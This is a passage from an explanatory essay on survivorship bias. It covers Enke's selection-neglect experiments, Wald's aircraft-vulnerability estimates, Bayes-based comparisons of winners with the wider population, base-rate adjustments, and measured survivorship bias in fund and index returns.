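(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 103

The average of the four visible numbers alone is 120, and the median answer was 110. In a comparison group whose screen also showed a 70 for each missing number, the median answer was 103.

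Enke compared each person's answers over eight tasks and found that about half the participants followed a recognizable rule. Of these, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely, so the 110 does not mean that most people corrected halfway.

Most participants could do the calculation. When Enke asked some of them to estimate the average of ten numbers that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% got it right. People also tended to ignore numbers that the computer had left out at random, when there was no selection to correct for. Practice with feedback on six earlier tasks did not help. In an earlier version of the study, participants who saw that others had reached different answers from the same numbers mostly kept their own.

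Making the task easier did help. In one comparison, the missing numbers were always 70s, but the visible ones were either all 130s or an awkward mixture such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. People neglected the missing 70s more often when the visible numbers were mixed, although both cases required the same correction. Enke concludes that the arithmetic distracted them from thinking about the missing numbers.

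### Advice from the best performers

A reader who allows for the missing failures might still want a winner's advice, since someone who does a thing well presumably knows how to do it. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* describes the main study. A hundred people played six 60-second rounds of Word Scramble, a game of finding words in a grid of letters, and then wrote advice for future players. The best players thought they had given the best advice.

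Another 2,085 people then played the game, some with advice from one of the hundred, chosen at random, and some without. The advice improved their scores, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. A study with darts had a similar result. People didn't know who had written their advice, but those advised by the best players believed it had helped them more. The best players made more suggestions, and readers seem to have taken the number of suggestions as a sign of quality.

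The weakness of these top players' advice is a separate problem from survivorship bias, because they were not just lucky guessers picked from a crowd. Levari and his colleagues suggest that a skilled person may no longer notice the basics, like a natural baseball player who never thinks to mention grip or balance. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's account had the same difficulty, as they could recognize an infection before they could say how. Winfrey could therefore be an excellent judge of an audience and still give newcomers useless advice.

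The finding may not apply to every kind of advice. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that players had little time to put the suggestions into practice, and that longer advice might eventually help. The studies also concerned advice on how to do something, so an investor who cannot teach others to invest may still be worth listening to about what to buy.

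### What warnings can do

Enke also tested a warning, placed in the instructions and on the screen, that told participants to pay attention to the numbers they could not see. On a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. This suggests that many participants had not been thinking about the missing numbers, although they had passed a test on how the computer chose what to show.

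In the dice game, Barron and colleagues asked some participants leading questions about the problem before they invested, and gave others a table that drew attention to the projects missing from the record. Neither reminder reduced the error. Using two dice instead of three did, though most of the error remained.

The difference may lie in what people have to do after they remember the missing cases. Enke's participants only had to count each missing number as 70. Investors in the dice game had to work out how many of the rejected projects would have failed. The people who saw five graduates or five dropouts could not fill in the missing founders, so they needed to ignore the list and return to what they had thought before. The questions they answered made sure they knew the examples were selected, but included no instruction to do this.

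People who try to account for the failures they can't see may also assume too few of them. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, points to a 2025 paper by Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley, Kim and Polimeni about how people underestimate the frequency of failure. People also don't reliably judge the quality of the evidence they can see. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports a paid online experiment in which about half the participants failed to infer that people with more to gain from paying attention would give more accurate answers.

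In theory, people who know exactly how examples were selected can correct for the selection. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people who learn from others' decisions can reach the truth by giving more weight to the kinds of decision they are less likely to see. If a success is ten times as likely to be reported as a failure, each reported failure should count ten times as much as each reported success. But Zhao also shows that even tiny errors about how likely each kind is to be seen can lead to mistakes that more observations do not correct. Readers of a business magazine usually have only a rough idea of how much more likely the magazine is to report a success than a failure.

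## Correcting for the people who failed

Readers can correct for missing failures without knowing how much more likely a magazine is to report a success than a failure, if they know something else about the entrants. The most useful fact is how many there were. If 1,000 people opened restaurants on intuition and ten got rich, readers can tell that getting rich was rare without finding the other 990. Other facts are less useful, and each requires its own assumptions.

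### When the total is known

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and his colleagues in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked on a harder problem of this kind. The military wanted to know how dangerous a hit was to an aircraft. It knew how many aircraft went out and how many came back, and it could count the holes in those that returned, but it couldn't examine the ones that had been shot down.

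In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, Wald (1980) works through an example with 400 aircraft. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 are lost. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20, that each hit is equally dangerous regardless of earlier hits, and that no aircraft took more than five hits.

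Call the chance of surviving a hit q. Only a fraction q of the aircraft hit once come back, so the 32 that returned with one hole must be what remains of a group of 32 ÷ q. Aircraft hit twice come back with probability q², so the 20 with two holes come from a group of 20 ÷ q², and so on. Together these groups have to include all 80 aircraft that did not return untouched:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

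The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing the aircraft down. The equation also gives an estimate of how many hits the lost aircraft would have taken if they had stayed in the air.

| Hits | Returned | Estimated size of the original group | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
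| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The same arithmetic would work for 400 restaurants if we counted risky decisions made on a hunch instead of hits. The owners still in business would report 102 hunches, none of which had closed a restaurant. But if hunches had closed the other 20 restaurants, each hunch would have had a 15% chance of ending the business.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous. If accumulated damage can make later hits more dangerous, Wald's equation has many solutions. In the most extreme one, the first four hits never down an aircraft, 22 aircraft take a fifth, and only two of them return. The chance of surviving five hits would then be 9%, compared with 45% if all hits are equally dangerous. Wald therefore calculated the range of answers consistent with the data under weaker assumptions. He also allowed for luck. In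 another invented example, with 500 aircraft and 25 losses, his 95% limits for the chance that a single hit downs an aircraft run from about 9% to 20%.

To find out which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable, Wald needed to know how hits were spread in combat, not just where the returning aircraft had holes. If all those holes are in the fuselage, the enemy may never hit the engines, or every engine hit may be fatal. Wald proposed estimating the spread of hits from the area each part exposes to enemy fire, or by firing dummy bullets. He could then compare each part's share of the hits with its share of the holes in survivors. In his example, 359 of 400 aircraft return with 202 holes between them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 85%.

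| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of holes in returning aircraft | Chance that a hit there is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The chance of surviving an engine hit is (0.193 ÷ 0.269) × 0.85, or 61%. The returning aircraft have fewer engine holes than the engines' size predicts because many aircraft hit there did not come back. The fuselage has the most holes, and a hit there is rarely fatal.

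In the popular version of this story, officers want to armor the parts with the most holes and Wald tells them to armor the parts with the fewest. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of that scene and found only the memoranda and two vague remarks in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had belonged to the same group as Wald. He later learned of a note in which Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald had reasoned from the missing hits. This supports the central idea but not the confrontation. Casselman also writes that Wald did not mention what the military should do, which is almost right, but Wald does remark in the last memorandum that results like these can help in deciding where to put armor. According to a cover letter to the reprinted memoranda, analysts used his method on data from the Korean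 and Vietnam wars.

The red dots in the famous picture of an aircraft are made up, not wartime evidence. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the picture to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web design conferences, who put the dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005. Later versions use other aircraft. Some of the dots cover the tanks between the inner engines, which German wartime training material marked as a weak spot, so returning bombers should have had few holes there.

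### When only the winners are known

Wald compared the holes in returning planes with the area exposed to fire, and the same kind of comparison works for people. Often nobody knows how many people have tried a method, but researchers can compare how common it is among winners with how common it is in the population.

Lifchits and colleagues derive the rule in an appendix to their experiment on founders. By Bayes' theorem, a dropout's chance of success is

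P(success | dropout) = P(dropout | success) × P(success) ÷ P(dropout)

The formula for graduates is the same with "graduate" in place of "dropout". Both contain P(success), the overall success rate, which cancels when the dropout formula is divided by the graduate formula. Dropouts are therefore more likely to succeed than graduates exactly when they make up a larger share of successful founders than of all founders. How many times more likely they are equals the odds of being a dropout among successful founders divided by the same odds among all founders.

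A commenter under *Explicit and tacit rationality* gave an example with made-up numbers, in which 99% of all people are irrational but only 90% of millionaires are. Rational people are then 11 times as likely to become millionaires. In a population of a million with 1,000 millionaires, 100 of the 10,000 rational people would be millionaires, or 1%, compared with 900 of the 990,000 irrational people, or 0.09%. Interviews with millionaires alone would instead suggest that irrationality makes people rich, since nine out of ten of them are irrational.

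The rule can also show that people who use a method are less likely to succeed, even when most winners use it. Suppose 60% of successful founders say they followed their gut, and so do 70% of all founders. Then founders who say so were about 0.64 times as likely to succeed as the others.

The winners have to be a representative sample, however, and five founders picked to make a point are not. The trait also has to mean the same thing in both groups, and Lifchits and colleagues show how easily its meaning shifts. According to an article they found, 57% of students have not finished college after six years, but only 33% drop out entirely. The rate is 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard. Suppose 20% of the founders of billion-dollar companies were dropouts. Compared with the 33%, dropping out would seem to halve a person's chances, and compared with Harvard's 2%, it would seem to multiply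 them by 12. Neither comparison is sound, because the founders' dropout rate should be compared with the rate among everyone who founded a similar company, successful or not.

Even a sound comparison gives only relative chances of success. Applying the rule to the hypothetical group of careful and bold people correctly shows that a bold person was 20 times as likely to reach the top. It doesn't show that bold people did worse on average, because the average also depends on what happened to those who didn't reach the top. It also doesn't show that boldness caused the success.

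A researcher who can find some of the failures can do better without finding them all. Lifchits and colleagues cite King and Zeng's work on rare outcomes, for which it is efficient to study every success and a small random sample of the failures. Suppose ten of 1,000 restaurants made their owners rich, and eight of those ten owners had opened on a feeling. The researcher traces 50 of the other 990 owners at random and finds that 30 of them also opened on a feeling. Each traced owner represents about 20 of the 990, so about 594 opened on a feeling and 396 did not. The success rates are then about 1.3% for owners who followed a feeling and 0.5% for those who did not. With only ten successes, luck could easily account for the difference, but the 50 interviews give the researcher most of the information that 990 would.

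### When only the payoffs are known

Sometimes a listener knows only what the winner gained and what a failure costs. Those two numbers are enough to work out how many failures the method can afford. If the winner gained $5 million and each failure cost $50,000, one win pays for

$5,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 100 failures

The method loses money on average if there are more than 100 failures for each winner, which means a success rate below about 1%.

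The listener can now judge whether that many people have tried, which is usually easier than guessing a probability. A way of writing songs that anybody can try in a weekend has almost certainly had more than 100 failures for each big hit. A method that requires a laboratory and a licence may have had fewer than 100 users. Learning of the winner from a magazine profile, as with Ana, also suggests that many people tried.

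The number of failures has to be compared with the number of winners. Suppose each failure loses $50,000 and each winner gains $5 million. With 1,000 failures, the method would lose money if it had produced one winner, but it would make money with 20 winners, because there would be only 50 failures for each. Lost salary also counts. If every entrant gives up $100,000 in salary, a failure costs $150,000, a winner gains $4.9 million, and the method breaks even at about 33 failures per winner.

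One big win can offset the net losses of more people if some of those who don't win big make modest gains. If half of them lose $50,000 and the other half make $10,000, they lose $20,000 each on average, so a $5 million win would offset the net losses of 250 of them.

### When only a few attempts are known

Even a complete record may be too short to trust. Suppose ten people tried a method and three succeeded, while similar methods succeed about 2% of the time. The observed 30% is probably mostly luck, but it is still some evidence that the method works better than similar ones.

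A standard compromise treats the base rate as if it were a record of earlier attempts and adds the new ones to it. If the base rate counts as 2 successes in 100, the estimate is

(2 + 3) ÷ (100 + 10) = 4.5%

The longer the real record, the less the base rate matters.

| Record | Observed success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 3% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 4.5% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 16% |
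| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% |

One known attempt that succeeded raises the estimate from 2% to about 3%. This holds only if the listener chose that person in advance.

Correcting for the people who failed can change a decision. If success earns $1 million and failure costs $50,000, a 30% success rate would make the method worth $265,000 on average to each entrant. At a corrected rate of 4.5%, each entrant would lose $2,750 on average.

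Giving the base rate the weight of 100 attempts is a judgement about how much success rates vary among similar methods. It suits a field where nearly all methods succeed between a fraction of 1% and 5% of the time. If success rates varied much more, the base rate might deserve the weight of only ten attempts, and the estimate would be (0.2 + 3) ÷ 20, or 16%. Anyone with records for many similar methods can measure this variation.

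Pulling an estimate towards the base rate also protects people from being misled by the luckiest of many methods, but it doesn't correct for attempts missing from the record. If the ten people had answered a request for stories, and another 40 had tried and failed but not answered, the estimate should be 5 in 150, or 3.3%.

### Which group to compare with

All of these corrections need a reference class, and most disagreements about particular people are about which one to use. The commenter who invented the millionaire figures asked whether Winfrey was really less rational than the average person in the group she came from, which the commenter described as poor black women pregnant at 14. gwern answered that this comparison leaves out what she did later. Few people ever start a company or take a similar risk, and very few keep going once they have enough money to retire. Her appetite for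 risk was therefore far from average, even if she had once been typical in other ways. gwern allowed that she might still be more rational than her peers overall, if their other problems were bad enough.

Comparing her with the group she was born into shows how far she rose, while the results of the people who took similar risks show whether the risks were good ones. Somebody deciding whether to copy her needs to know how the same risk turned out for people who took it from about the same position.

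The most relevant comparison group often has the fewest records. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. For someone opening a café, that may be new businesses in general. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new US business establishments close within a year, roughly half within five years and about two-thirds within ten.

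These figures correct the exaggerated belief that nearly every new business fails, but they measure how long firms last, not how much their owners make. An owner may close a profitable business to retire or keep a losing one open for years. A founder who needs one win of $5 million for every 100 failures learns little from the fact that half of all firms last five years.

The café owner might also know of five similar cafés nearby, four of which lasted five years. The owner can combine this short record, an 80% survival rate, with the 50% base rate from the larger group. If the owner counts the base rate as 10 survivals in 20, the estimate is 14 in 25, or 56%.

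Most people who hear a base rate can think of a reason it does not apply to them. Sometimes they are right, but a trait that most of the group shares cannot raise the odds much. Suppose 10% of founders succeed and 80% believe they are unusually determined. Even if every success came from that 80%, their success rate would be only 12.5%. A trait that only 20% of founders have could raise the rate to as much as 50%. Passion and a strong feeling that the idea will work are common among founders, so the base rate already includes their effect. Winfrey's speaking prizes and radio job were much rarer among teenagers who wanted to be on television, so they could justify a higher estimate for her.

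To justify a higher estimate of success, a trait must be more common beforehand among founders who succeed than among those who fail. Rarity alone is not enough, since left-handed founders are rare too. If successful founders were three times as likely as failed ones to have had a paying customer before they started, having one would triple a founder's odds of success, raising a 10% chance to 25%. People should choose the trait before they know the result. Otherwise, a winner can always define a group so narrow that it contains only the winner and has a 100% success rate.

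The choice of group doesn't matter when every plausible group leads to the same decision. If a method breaks even at a 1% success rate and the plausible groups have rates of 3% and 8%, both are above break-even. If the rates are 0.3% and 3%, it's worth working out which group is right, or the entrant can start with a small trial whose loss they could afford if the lower rate is right.

### What happens when the failures are put back

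Researchers can measure survivorship bias directly in finance because old records sometimes still exist. A mutual fund pools savers' money to buy shares or bonds. Fund companies close funds that do badly or merge them into better ones, and the closed or merged funds drop out of many lists of past performance. If 100 funds start and the 60 worst eventually close, 25 of the remaining 40 were in the top quarter of the original 100.

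*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) cites American studies in which leaving out closed funds raised the average return by 1 to 2 percentage points a year. Another account of one of these, the study by Elton, Gruber and Blake, gives a figure of 0.9 points. Even one point adds up, since savings that grow at 7% a year for 20 years end up 21% larger than savings that grow at 6%.

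Ranse then measured the effect in the Nifty Smallcap 250, an index of smaller companies on India's National Stock Exchange. The exchange doesn't publish past lists of members, so people often test a strategy's past performance on today's members. Ranse used daily trading files, which include companies that later disappeared, to reconstruct the membership from September 2016 to September 2025. By this reconstruction, 1,437 companies had belonged to the index at some point, and 252 were still in it. The current members had returned 26.17% a year and the full set 21.23%. At those rates, 1,000 rupees would have grown to about 8,100 over nine years with the current members and about 5,700 with all of them.

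Only some of the missing companies had failed. Of the 1,437, Ranse classes 16.1% as delisted, 33.2% as having shrunk too much for the index and 33.1% as having outgrown it. Leaving out the companies that outgrew the index should make the survivors look worse, because those companies had done well. The gap of almost five points is therefore probably the effect of leaving out the failures, partly offset by the effect of leaving out the successes.

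Another part of the gap comes from companies that were too small for the index in 2016 and later grew into it, rather than from failures. A test that starts with today's list includes that growth in the investor's return, although nobody following the index in 2016 would have owned those companies. By Ranse's description, the two portfolios differ in which companies they contain, and neither follows the dates on which companies joined and left, so the 21.23% is not quite what an index investor would have earned.

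The reconstruction is also approximate. The real index ranks companies by the total value of their shares, but Ranse had no data on the number of shares and ranked companies by the value of shares traded in a day. Ranse estimates that this gets the historical membership 85% to 90% right, and reports a perfect match with the 252 current members. The ranking rule selects exactly 250 companies, so it could not have produced that match by itself.

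Ranse advises investors to cut reported returns by 20% to 25% if they don't know whether a test included the companies that left. That cut may be reasonable for this index, which lost more than four-fifths of its companies in nine years. It would be too large for an American fund list if the bias there is one point on a return of 7%, and far too small for Brazil's day traders, nearly all of whom lost money.
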